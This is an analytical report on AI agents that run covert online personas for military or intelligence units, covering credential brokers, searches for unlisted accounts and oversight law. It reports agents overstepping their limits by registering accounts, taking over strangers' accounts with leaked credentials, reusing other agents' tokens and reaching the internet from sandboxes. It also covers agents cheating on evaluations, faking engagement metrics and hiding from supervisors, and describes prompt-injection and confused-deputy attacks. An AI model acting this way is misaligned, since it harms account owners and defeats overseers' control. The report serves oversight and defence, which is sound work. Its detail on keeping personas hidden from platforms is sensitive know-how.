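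An agent can also give away a password by mistake. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models invented account details and presented them with genuine and fake login pages. Every model sometimes sent details to a fake page, even when it had only been asked to sort an inbox. In other cases, the fake message concerned a real task that the agent could have completed through a trusted site. The best model did so without leaking details only 27.7% of the time. Personas often operate among people who have reason to expose them, and someone who captured the nurse's password could read her messages and write to her contacts in her name.

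A *token* is a temporary pass that a server issues in place of a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to trade one token for another. An agent can present one token that identifies its principal and another that identifies the agent, and receive a new token that works only for a particular service. Another standard, SPIFFE, can supply the agent's own identity. Software that implements SPIFFE checks a running program's environment, then issues the program a cryptographic identity document. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of such standards, reports that one widely used password vault now accepts these documents directly. The unit then does not need to give the agent a starting password for the vault.

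A short lifetime limits how long an agent can misuse a token, but an agent that sends a message every five seconds can still send 180 in 15 minutes. If the token permits changes to the account, the agent can also replace the recovery address in that time and keep the account permanently. The agent may also pass the token to another agent. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, ties the token to a cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without the key. This helps against theft, but an agent that can read the key can share it along with the token.

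Tokens also work only if the service receiving them supports them. A unit can add that support to its own systems, but a health forum will accept only what it accepts from its other members, usually a password. A persona unit would therefore probably use tokens between the agent and the broker, and passwords between the broker and outside services.

The broker then acts as a proxy, so the agent has no outside credential to lose, but it can still do whatever the proxy allows. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) rated eight threats before and after adding such a proxy, on a scale up to 25. The threat from users pasting secrets into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the threat from connections with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. Hiding an account's password from the agent does not remove the account's right to delete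 posts, for example. The ratings are judgements by employees of the company that makes the proxy, so the difference between the two threats is more informative than the exact scores.

If a person operates the account and the agent has no other connection to the internet, the agent cannot send anything itself. But the operator may stop reading the drafts carefully. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by the US standards institute NIST, warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. It also says that agents can use an ordinary feature for asking questions to request a user's credentials. An agent that only drafts could therefore give the operator a plausible reason to share the nurse's password, so operators need a firm rule never to type passwords into the conversation.

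A unit can use different designs for different actions. In Ganesan's proposal, a person signs a *mandate* that lists the services and actions an agent may use, and approves the riskiest actions separately, if necessary on another device. Each approval covers one exact action, so the agent cannot reuse it. It would make sense for a persona unit to require separate approval for payments, new accounts and changes to login details, and to let the agent answer approved contacts through the proxy.

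### What the tests have measured

Jin and colleagues used prompts to try to make an agent reveal the key for a web service. Two comparison systems that gave the agent direct access to the key exposed it in every trial, while the broker never did. The researchers also tried to get the agents to use their keys outside the permitted scope, but no attempt succeeded on any system, with or without a broker. The experiment is good evidence that a broker hides keys, but it cannot show that a broker reduces misuse.

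Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on a working product in September 2026, and it passed all of them. A request to GitHub succeeded although the program that sent it had no key. The researchers did not find the key in the program's files or settings, and the proxy did not attach it to requests to other websites. This matters for phishing because a proxy that links each password to one address will not send it to a lookalike page. One connection failed because the proxy put the key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked. The researchers describe their study as small, and they did not test tools that operate a browser, which most personas would need.

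The closest thing to a field report is *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), which describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit in March 2026 found 12 keys in the start-up file of one agent's machine. Maiti's solution is a proxy beside each agent that holds all the agent's keys. The summary describes the proxy as part of an architecture the company had deployed, but the main text calls it the target of a migration, and the newest machines in use still kept keys in protected files. The paper therefore confirms that the problem exists outside laboratories, but not that the proxy solved it.

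Other research is sparse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, places only two papers in its category for identity and credential delegation. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that agent systems "still rely on ad-hoc secret handling".

None of these tests used an account under a false name on a platform that was trying to detect such accounts. Such a test would need to measure whether the broker keeps the browser's cookie from the agent, and whether the broker's own traffic makes the persona look automated, which an ordinary business would not mind.

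### What the official project covers

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has started work on practical guidance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project that would apply OAuth, SPIFFE and other existing standards to AI agents. They ask industry how to give an agent as few rights as possible when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to tie its actions to a human's authorisation. Both questions would be familiar to a unit that runs covert personas.

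The concept paper, published in February 2026, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre has since released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), uses "SI" ("super intelligence") to mean AI and still lists the project as soliciting comments. The page does not offer the planned practice guide, so a unit that wants a broker now has to design one from general standards.

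A finished guide would probably suit a persona unit's internal systems, because Booth and colleagues concentrate on organisations that control both the agents and the systems those agents use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, and the nurse is such an agent from the forum administrator's point of view.

### Visible inside, hidden outside

Much of the wider work on agent identity is meant to help outsiders recognise an agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose IDs that would help investigators trace an incident to a particular agent and act against that agent alone. They expect that businesses could ask for more information from these IDs as agents take on more complex roles. Payment companies are already moving in this direction. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants.

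A covert service wants to hide its agent's identity from the forum, but its own commanders need to know it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) distinguish a *local identifier*, which has meaning only within one organisation's systems, from a *global identifier*, which anyone on the internet can use to refer to the agent. They suggest mapping global identifiers to local ones so that the home organisation can vouch for its agent. A covert unit could give each agent a local identifier and no global one.

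The token-exchange standard makes a similar distinction between *delegation*, where the token names both the principal and the agent acting for it, and *impersonation*, where the service receiving the token cannot tell the agent from the principal. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing impersonation with delegation because impersonation leaves nobody clearly accountable. A covert unit could use delegation as far as the broker and, beyond it, a form of impersonation in which the impersonated person does not exist.

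In the nurse's case, the agent's request to the broker would carry a token naming the agent and the officer responsible for the tasking. The broker would check and record both names, then remove them. The forum would receive only the nurse's login, browser details and network exit. If the forum later complained about a message, the unit's inspectors could look up which agent sent it and under which order.

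The standards for such records are unfinished. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone else. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes formats for recording a chain of agents and services, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Both proposals are drafts. A unit that bought its agents and its broker from different suppliers might have to define its own format to trace an action from one log to the other.

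Some security features would also undermine a persona's cover. Ganesan's design proves to each outside service that the agent's key is in secure hardware, and he warns that different services can link these proofs. If two personas used proofs from the same device, a forum and a mail provider that compared the proofs might discover that the personas are connected. A unit could still use such proofs between the agent and the broker, where linking them is harmless and probably useful.

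Secrecy also removes outside witnesses. In Ganesan's design, the program that holds the keys runs separately from the agent and logs each action it authorises. It also sends each service a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, so that if anyone later rewrites the log, it will no longer match the fingerprint. A covert unit cannot send these fingerprints to the forum, so it would need an inspector outside the unit to hold them, for the same reason that Force should not have held the only keys to Nob's messages. The log would be very valuable to an opponent because it links every persona to an agent and an order. An inspector who holds only the fingerprints can detect changes without keeping another copy of those links.

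It is unclear how much wider use of agent IDs would interfere with covert work. Chan and colleagues expect that services dealing only with agents could require an ID, but that other services would find this harder. A forum for people, for example, could hardly require agent IDs, because its human members would not have them. IDs can also be stolen, and *AI Identity* notes that in one protocol for communication between agents, operators describe their own agents and nobody else checks the descriptions. Covert agents would therefore have the most difficulty on services that admit only agents and have a trusted party check their IDs.

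### Where a broker stops helping

A broker can confirm that the right agent is using the right account, but the agent may still be following someone else's instructions. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user asking an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, where one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this to a finance agent without mentioning that it only has permission to read, and the payment system receives a valid credential and pays. Similarly, a forum member could plant an instruction that leads the nurse's agent to tell an approved contact something useful to an opponent. The persona, recipient and channel would all match the tasking, so checking them would not stop the message.

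Agents can also borrow one another's permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks permission to do something and asks another agent that has it. For example, the nurse's agent might not be allowed to write to a certain journalist, but a second agent's tasking may cover him. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) addresses such risks by requiring that every step be traceable to a human's permission, and Ganesan adds that an agent must never pass on more authority than it has. Both rules work if agents hand over tasks through the broker. If the nurse's agent sends the second agent an informal note instead, the request to write to the journalist will appear to come from the second agent's own tasking. The unit would have to restrict what its agents can say to each other, or at least record it.

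*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also warns that agents can keep running after their supervising agent has stopped. When a tasking ends, the broker should therefore cancel every permission granted for it, including any that the agent has passed on.

A broker controls only the credentials it holds, so an agent with another route to the internet can open an account elsewhere. NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited rights may also find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

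The most serious failure would be a break-in at the broker, which Jin and colleagues call a "high-value target". Their security claims assume that no attacker has full control of the machine running the broker. In a similar case that did not involve an agent, Hugging Face disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers stored for their hosted applications, and it advised those affected to replace them. Kenney and colleagues stress that this does not prove the intruder took or used every secret. A persona unit in the same position would still have to treat every account in its pool as exposed, but changing 500 passwords in one afternoon could show a platform that the accounts are linked.

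A unit could limit the damage from a break-in by giving each mission its own broker. With ten brokers of 50 personas each, a single break-in would expose 50 identities. Separate brokers would also help protect cover, since personas that share a broker may share technical traces in their traffic and go inactive together when it fails. However, the unit would have to maintain and monitor ten systems, and a neglected one may be easier to break into than a single well-kept broker.

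Jin and colleagues suggest running the broker's sensitive parts in a hardware-protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. This would make the passwords harder to steal, but it would not help against an intruder or agent that could write a false tasking, because the broker would then use the passwords as ordered.

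## Finding accounts that are on no inventory

A credential broker can list every account whose credentials it holds, but that list won't include a shadow persona. A unit has to look for it in records such as phone bills, bank statements and network logs, which were kept for other reasons. Which records help depends on how the agent got the account.

### Four origins of a shadow persona

An agent can *register* an account, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub in the UK test. Registering usually leaves the most evidence, because the service sends a code to a mailbox or phone, and a paid account requires a payment.

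An agent can also *take over* a stranger's account with leaked credentials. OpenAI's agents did this during the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) describes another case from tests by its contractor Irregular. The invented target in one test happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site, then found and used credentials for operating it. A takeover involves no sign-up or bill. The account's owner may notice a strange login, but will probably blame a criminal.

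Agents can gain access to accounts through other agents. In the UK test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused the GitHub token that another agent had exposed, and in the same run it registered new accounts with other companies. An investigator who searched that run only for sign-ups would have missed the GitHub account.

Finally, an agent can keep using a *retired* persona if the unit removed it from the inventory without closing its accounts. These accounts should be the easiest to find, because old copies of the inventory list them. Somebody can look up each profile and see whether it has posted since its removal.

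### What the records show and what a covert service disguises

No single record covers all four origins, and a covert service disguises part of each record on purpose.

| Record | Accounts it can reveal | Accounts it misses | What the service disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification e-mails and texts | New registrations; retired accounts that still receive login codes | Accounts opened with a token, or verified through a mailbox the unit doesn't know | The names on its mailboxes and phone contracts |
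| Payments | Paid accounts; retired personas that still cost money | Free accounts and those a stranger pays for | Who is paying |
| Server rentals | Machines rented with the unit's money | Hijacked machines and free hosting | The name of the customer |
| Network exits | Any account the agent reaches directly from the unit's systems | Accounts the agent uses through an outside relay | Where the traffic comes from |
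| Notices from platforms | Accounts of any origin that attract complaints | Accounts that nobody has complained about | The owner's real contact details |

The disguise is meant for outsiders, so it need not hamper the unit's own search for unlisted accounts. If the unit keeps a private record linking every false name, bank card and network exit to a persona, an auditor can spot a server bill that matches no persona. Without that record, the auditor sees a payment from one unfamiliar company to another and learns little more than the hosting firm knows.

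However, secrecy makes such a key hard to use. Few people are allowed to see it, and the clerk who pays the bills is unlikely to be one of them. An inspector looking for shadow personas would need access to the key, the bank records and the network logs together.

The agent can delete platform notices from the persona's mailbox. The unit can guard against this by copying incoming mail to a place the agent cannot reach, but only for mailboxes the unit knows about.

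The agent's own log is often a better starting point than these records, because it can show every account the agent touched, whatever its origin. The law firm Lowenstein advises companies to check whether they record the reuse and revocation of an agent's accounts, which of their records an agent can edit, and which would still exist after 90 days. Records for a persona pool need to be kept longer, since the accounts from the Philippines campaign stayed online for about three years after it ended.

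The search can do damage. If an inspector logs in to 20 suspicious accounts from one office to see who owns them, the platform may conclude that all 20 are connected.

### Estimating how many accounts a search has missed

A unit that has found some shadow personas will want to know how many remain. Ecologists have a similar problem with animals they cannot count one by one, and they use *capture-recapture*, which compares the results of two separate searches.

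Suppose a unit searches payments and server rentals and finds 40 accounts that are on no inventory. A separate search of the network logs finds 30. Of these, 24 appear in both lists, so the unit has found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different accounts.

The overlap shows how thorough the first search was. It had already found 24 of the 30 accounts in the second list, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the accounts, then 40 is 80% of the total:

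total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The estimate is therefore 50 accounts, including four that neither search has found. Because the counts are small, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 47 to 60, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that the two searches are independent, so an account found by one is no more likely than any other account to be found by the second. Shadow personas can easily violate this assumption. Suppose agents opened 20 more accounts through an outside relay, using free mailboxes. The accounts cost nothing, and the network logs show only a connection to the relay, so neither search finds them. The counts are still 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70. The formula can estimate only the number of accounts that the searches had some chance of finding.

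The estimate is also too low when some accounts are merely harder to find than others. Suppose there are 50 carelessly run accounts, of which each search finds 80%, and 100 carefully run ones, of which each search finds 10%. On average, each search finds 40 + 10 = 50 accounts, and 32 + 1 = 33 appear in both lists. The estimate is therefore 50 × 50 / 33, or about 76, but there are 150 accounts. Carelessly run accounts make up most of the overlap, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are.

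The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one search finds mainly paid accounts and the other mainly free ones, so that few accounts appear in both, or when the unit fails to notice that a username in one list and an e-mail address in the other belong to the same account. But an estimate that is too low seems the greater risk for a persona pool, because an agent that works through an outside relay can avoid several of the unit's records at once.

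An inspector could test the searches by opening 20 accounts through awkward routes, without telling the searchers, and counting how many they find. If they find five, the searches miss about three quarters of such accounts. The test covers only routes the inspector has thought of, and OpenAI's staff would probably not have thought to test for messages written as folder names.

### What the law requires of cover businesses

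Sections 431 to 437 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code let the Secretary of Defense authorise commercial activities that provide security for military intelligence collection abroad. Such a cover business may buy services, sign leases, use banks and set up companies, so it could pay for a persona's servers and phone contracts. Congress passed these provisions in 1991, eight years after Yellow Fruit set up its cover company.

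The law provides for several checks:

- *Audit*: A designated organisation within the Defense Department must audit the use of the money that each business generates at least once a year. The results go to the congressional defence and intelligence committees by 31 December.
- *Surplus*: The business may spend its income on its own necessary expenses and must pay the rest into the Treasury.
- *Approval*: Every proposed business needs a legal review. The Secretary or the deputy must personally approve sensitive activities, and the department must coordinate each one with the CIA in advance. It must also coordinate activities inside the United States with the FBI.
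- *Oversight*: The department's regulations must name a single office to oversee all these activities and provide for internal audit controls.

The department may not start any new business under this authority after 31 December 2028, although Congress has already extended the deadline 11 times.

Section 433 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense waive federal rules on matters such as spending, purchasing and record-keeping if following them would create an unacceptable risk of exposing an intelligence activity. The waiver must be in writing and list the rules it sets aside, and only a few senior officials may sign one. An inspector may therefore find that an ordinary record does not exist, but should at least find the waiver that explains why.

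Congress has also stopped requiring some routine information. In 2003 it repealed the requirement for prompt notice whenever the department set up a company under these provisions, and in 2011 it repealed the requirement for an annual report on certain activities. The Secretary must still keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities that the department plans to authorise.

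These checks would catch only some shadow personas. The annual audit covers money that a business generates, and a company set up to rent servers may generate none, so an auditor would have to rely on the internal controls or on other audits of government spending. The provisions cover intelligence collection, so a pool that serves only influence operations would need a different legal basis. Auditors also start from authorised businesses. They could find an unexplained server on a cover company's bill, much as investigators followed payments to Force's unauthorised personas, but a free mailbox or a stranger's account would not appear in the books.

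### Unapproved messaging among Pentagon staff

People also work through channels that their organisation does not control. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (December 2025) reviewed seven of the office's reports from 2021 to 2024 on staff who used unapproved messaging systems for official business. Department policy forbids this with few exceptions, and anyone who does it must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. The seven reports describe repeated violations. As of September 2025, the department had not yet carried out 22 of their 48 recommendations.

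The staff had various reasons. Air Force personnel in Romania, who were handling the movement of military equipment to Ukraine, lacked the approved equipment they needed. Some people working from home during the pandemic used unauthorised video applications because their organisations were not ready for so much remote work. Others thought the applications looked secure. In one office, four of the director's 11 subordinates reported a perception that people used an unauthorised application to avoid the rules on keeping and releasing records.

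The review does not measure how common unapproved use is, and Pentagon officials disagreed about whether anyone could. The DoD Office of Inspector General asked the under secretary for intelligence and security to find out. The under secretary's office replied that unapproved use was probably widespread but that it could not produce an accurate figure. It had no authority to search everyone's devices, and it did not expect a survey to give helpful answers. Finding an application on a government phone would prove little, because staff may install some applications for private use.

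The office offered to use a questionnaire planned for 2027 to ask the department's organisations whether their leaders knew of such use. It would tell the leaders not to ask their staff. The inspector general rejected the plan as too slow and too limited, and pointed to existing methods for estimating how many people break a rule.

None of this is evidence about how often AI agents open accounts. Agents should also be easier to inspect than staff, since they have no private phones.

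### Cleaning up without revealing the owner

Once a unit finds a shadow persona, it has to decide how to remove it. After the UK test, AISI cleaned up with GitHub's help. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of other services its agents had used. Both organisations could involve outside companies because it was publicly known that they tested AI agents.

A covert service that asked GitHub for the same help would have to explain why it was responsible for the account. GitHub could then use the account's traffic and browser details to look for the rest of the persona pool. Even if the request revealed nothing else, it would confirm that a government was behind the account.

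How much the unit can do alone depends on where the account came from. It can log in to a registered or retired account and close it if the agent has not changed the password. It should not close an account that the agent took from a stranger. It can stop its own agent from using that account, but the owner also needs to know that the credentials have leaked. If agents inherited the account from one another, the unit should read what they stored there before closing it, because it may include credentials for other accounts.

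Closing an account also doesn't warn the people who dealt with it. A developer who accepted a file from a false colleague would still have it. The unit could send an anonymous warning, but an unsigned message urging someone to change a password or delete a file looks a lot like an attack. The unit could also pose as an ordinary user and report its own persona for abuse. That might get the account removed, but it deceives the platform a second time and may prompt the investigation the unit wants to avoid.

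Staying silent may not protect the unit for long. X used its own data to trace Central Command's accounts to Tampa. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI had identified its own models as the cause, and it reported the incident to law enforcement, according to Lowenstein. A platform that identifies the owner itself has less reason to keep quiet than one the owner approached.

A government could reduce the conflict by choosing an intermediary in advance, such as a cybersecurity agency that already sends warnings to companies. The unit would give the agency the account names and the list of people to warn, and the agency would pass these on without naming the unit. The platform might still guess that a government operation had gone wrong, but it would not learn which one. The unit would have to trust the agency with a secret, and this is easier to arrange before an incident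 than while a malicious file is still available for download.

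## Whether access to a persona pool adds to the danger

AI agents can misuse accounts without a persona pool, as they did at AISI and OpenAI in 2026. Access to a pool adds to the danger only if it makes misuse more likely, more harmful or harder to stop. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. *Supply*: A pool contains things that an agent would otherwise find hard to get.
2. *Cover*: Covert work makes concealment look normal.
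3. *Reason*: An agent might have a reason to use the pool outside its tasking.
4. *Oversight*: The agent's principals might not notice.

An agent with no reason to exceed its authority would not misuse the pool, and principals who noticed misuse immediately could stop it. The premises about supply and cover determine how much worse the misuse would be than if the agent had started without the pool.

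### Published views on state cyber agents

Most published work on military cyber agents concerns breaking into networks rather than running personas, but some of its reasoning applies to both. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defines "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" as AI systems that can conduct cyber operations on their own "at the level of sophisticated criminal groups" and possibly of intelligence agencies, according to an article in Just Security. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* lists sustained loss of control over such agents as one of two *tail risks* (unlikely but severe outcomes). The other is a cyber operation that accidentally escalates towards nuclear conflict.

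In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect states to build agents that attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because the threat of such attacks gives a state leverage over its opponents. Competition would then push states to deploy these agents before testing them fully. A physical weapon that escapes human control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but an agent that copies itself across the internet does not, and defenders would have to find every copy.

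They answer three objections:

- *Agents are too fragile to work unsupervised.* Dubber and Lazar reply that network traffic follows fixed formats, which makes it easier to interpret than a battlefield. Two much simpler programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017.
- *Defenders would notice such a large model moving between computers.* Thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection.
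- *States could ban these agents.* A ban would be hard to verify, because states would have to reveal the software weaknesses that their weapons exploit.

When they wrote, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that a state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 targets. Another article in Just Security says that 80 to 90% of the operation was automated. People ordered the attack and did the rest of the work, so the operation is evidence of what agents can do but not evidence that a state lost control of one.

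A persona pool would add little to the worst case that Dubber and Lazar describe. The Air Force's 2010 request covered nine private servers, and nine ordinary rented servers almost certainly could not run a leading AI model. An agent might split a model across many machines, but Dubber and Lazar concede that network delays and limited bandwidth would slow the model. The identities, network exits and money in a pool are more useful for deceiving people than for running copies of a model.

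*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that writes to a stranger under the wrong name falls far short of this definition if the unit can still revoke its credentials. A persona pool is more likely to lead to smaller harms, such as fraud, an exposed mission or an attack on a bystander.

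### What a pool gives an agent

Identity checks are probably the best reason to think that a persona pool adds to the danger. In AISI's 2025 RepliBench tests, AI models could rent computing power from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. Newer models may do better, but with an established persona, somebody has already passed the checks, and the agent also gets a phone number, a means of payment and a history.

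Established accounts may also last longer. GitHub suspended the agents' shared account during the UK test, whereas the Philippines accounts stayed on X for years after their campaign. The comparison is imperfect because malicious code attracts complaints much faster than an old profile that posts nothing. But an agent with a pool could likewise keep its personas inactive until it needed them.

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence against the premise that access to a persona pool adds to the danger, because the agents had no pool and still obtained accounts, including one that looked well established. A unit can also revoke the credentials of its own personas, but not those of a stranger's account.

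The main danger of the persona pool is that an agent could use a persona's phone number and bank card to open accounts elsewhere that the unit does not know about and cannot revoke. The unit can remove much of this danger by keeping phone numbers and payments out of the agent's reach, even if the agent continues to post as the persona.

### When concealment looks normal

An agent that runs a persona would have the same kind of cover as Force, whose crimes looked much like his approved work. The wish for deniability can weaken supervision further. Dubber and Lazar warn governments not to give autonomous cyber agents to *proxies*, outside groups that act on a state's behalf, because these groups may lack the discipline and technical oversight to prevent misuse. States use proxies partly so that nobody can trace an operation to them, and for the same reason they may prefer not to keep full records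 of what a proxy's agents do.

An agent that learns to lie for covert work might also become more willing to mislead its own commanders. AI companies generally train their models to be honest, but a persona unit needs one that lies convincingly to strangers. This is speculation, and models may have no trouble lying to strangers while staying honest with their commanders, as is presumably true of most undercover officers.

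However, a covert unit has some advantages in detecting misconduct. It can check each persona against its assigned exit and contacts. It also has more reason than a laboratory to expect deception, and it may already employ people to look for disloyal insiders. Whether concealment hides an agent from its commanders therefore depends mainly on the unit's records and whether anyone compares them.

### Why an agent might use the pool outside its tasking

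In the incidents of 2026, agents mostly broke rules to complete a task or improve a score. Their training may explain this. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers reward models for solving problems by any means available, or more precisely for convincing people that they have solved them. The article discusses a METR study of whether AI systems could start running inside AI companies without permission, which it calls "rogue deployments". METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

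A persona mission could reward the same habit. Suppose a commander judges an influence campaign by how many replies its posts receive. The agent could increase that number by having idle personas reply, and the commander would think the campaign was succeeding. The agent could do this without any desire for power or money, simply because replies are easier to fake than to earn.

There is much less evidence that agents gather resources for their own sake. Some of OpenAI's agents came close when they collected credentials that might be useful to the group, but the group was still trying to pass a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes assessing loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

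A persona pool might even make an agent less likely to overstep. The agents of 2026 often improvised because a task was nearly impossible or a tool was missing. An agent with a working mailbox, a suitable network exit and a budget would meet fewer of these obstacles, so taking the pool away could lead it to use stolen accounts. But a pool would not help on missions that reward cheating, because spare personas make cheating easier.

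Outsiders can also have a reason to misuse a pool, since someone who hides instructions in a message to the agent would gain more from a whole pool than from a single account.

### Whether commanders would notice

Some military writers think that commanders can manage AI agents much as they manage people. An essay in War on the Rocks treats agents as subordinates whose abilities a commander must understand before giving orders. Tests of particular skills would certify what each agent can do, so that commanders could give it only orders it is qualified to carry out. The writer also reports getting agents to work from a commander's intent in experiments at home, after some failures. On this view, the military needs better testing of agents more than it needs a new system of command.

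The US military already controls offensive cyber operations closely. According to an article on the Hoover Institution's website, authority to conduct them generally lies with senior regional commanders, Cyber Command or the headquarters of the services. Marine commanders in the field can request an operation, but the process can be "arduous and time-consuming". OpenAI's agents needed no comparable permission before each test.

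The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* also cautions that people tend to treat AI as the main cause of legal concerns without checking their assumptions. However, it addresses the law of armed conflict, and much persona work takes place in peacetime.

A commander cannot tell from prior approval what an agent does during a mission. An article from the Modern War Institute describes an "authority gap" between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises before anyone can intervene. It calls the gap a command problem, not a technology problem, so a better model would not solve it. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, called balancing the risks "a delicate dance" because agents move much faster than people, according to the military technology association AFCEA.

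Slow approval also creates pressure to delegate. The Hoover article proposes a mathematical model for finding cases where delegating authority to lower commanders might be useful. If agents make operations cheaper, units will probably ask to run more of them, and senior commanders may respond by granting broader permissions.

Researchers at the US Army's cyber institute are less confident that control will keep up. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) describe a "control deficit", in which agents' abilities grow faster than the means of using them responsibly. They find shortfalls in technical reliability, in trust between people and agents, and in governance, and argue that each makes the others harder to fix. For example, an operator who cannot follow an agent's decisions will struggle to enforce even a good rule. Their analysis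 is informed judgement rather than measurement, based on three months of expert discussions and a literature review. According to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*, the IAPS researchers Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon also see a shortfall in governance, arguing that existing legal and policy frameworks were not designed for autonomous cyber agents.

Military supervision may well be stricter than a laboratory's, but fewer people can correct its mistakes. A covert unit cannot count on the kind of outside help that AISI and OpenAI had in 2026, so it has to find most of its own mistakes. Using private contractors could further reduce the number of informed supervisors. The Just Security article that quotes IAPS's definition discusses a US government memo that seems to leave room for companies to run AI-based cyber operations for the government, possibly with long-running agents.

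### Three settings compared

An agent can do serious damage without personas. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry that lets an AI system manage military supplies. The system, which needs no account outside the ministry, reroutes deliveries according to its own assessment of threats and gives its supervisors explanations that satisfy them. Over six months it creates hidden weaknesses in the supply chain, and when a real disruption occurs, important forward positions run short.

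The table compares such a closed network with a covert mission and with an ordinary commercial agent, such as one that answers a company's customers.

| | Closed military network | Covert mission on the open internet | Ordinary commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can use | Military data and systems | Personas, network exits, money and contacts | The company's own accounts and budget |
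| How concealment looks | Suspicious | Normal, unless it differs from the tasking | Suspicious |
| Likely reason to overstep | To meet a target or get past an obstacle | The same, or instructions from a contact | The same, or instructions from a customer |
| Who might notice | Network defenders and commanders | A few people who know the mission | The company, its customers, platforms and the model's supplier |
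| Help from outsiders | Rarely necessary | Difficult to request without revealing the owner | Easy to request |

A mistake on a closed network could do the most harm, because the agent's decisions may affect troops directly. Such a network may also be less closed than its owners think, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet from sandboxes that were supposed to prevent it. Commercial agents will probably cause the most incidents in total because there are so many of them. The particular danger of a covert mission is that misuse could continue for a long time before anyone stops it.

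### Which premise matters most

The length of time depends on both the platform and the unit, because either can stop the misuse:

duration of misuse = the shorter of (time until the platform acts) and (time until the unit acts)

Suppose a platform would suspend a newly opened account after 3 days of misuse, but would take 60 days to suspend an established persona.

| When the unit acts | Misuse of a new account lasts | Misuse of an established persona lasts |
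|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| After 10 days | 3 days | 10 days |
| Never | 3 days | 60 days |

The figures are invented, but the result holds for any account that a platform trusts more than a new one. If the unit acts before the platform would have suspended a new account, the persona's good reputation does not prolong the misuse. If the unit never acts, misuse lasts 20 times as long in this example. The pool could even shorten misuse, because a unit that monitors its own personas may notice a problem sooner than it would on an account it doesn't know about.

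The argument therefore depends most on the premise that principals might not notice misuse, which may become more plausible as models improve. Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR expects the "plausible robustness" of rogue deployments inside AI companies to increase substantially within months. If agents also get better at hiding from their supervisors, a unit that now needs a day to notice misuse may need longer.

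The same premise, about supervision, has the least direct evidence. There is good evidence that agents sometimes overstep to finish a task, and some of it should apply to a persona unit, which would probably use similar models. The failures of supervision at OpenAI and AISI are much weaker evidence about a military command, which has different staff, rules and habits. Persona units keep their methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly they notice misuse or which row of the table describes them.
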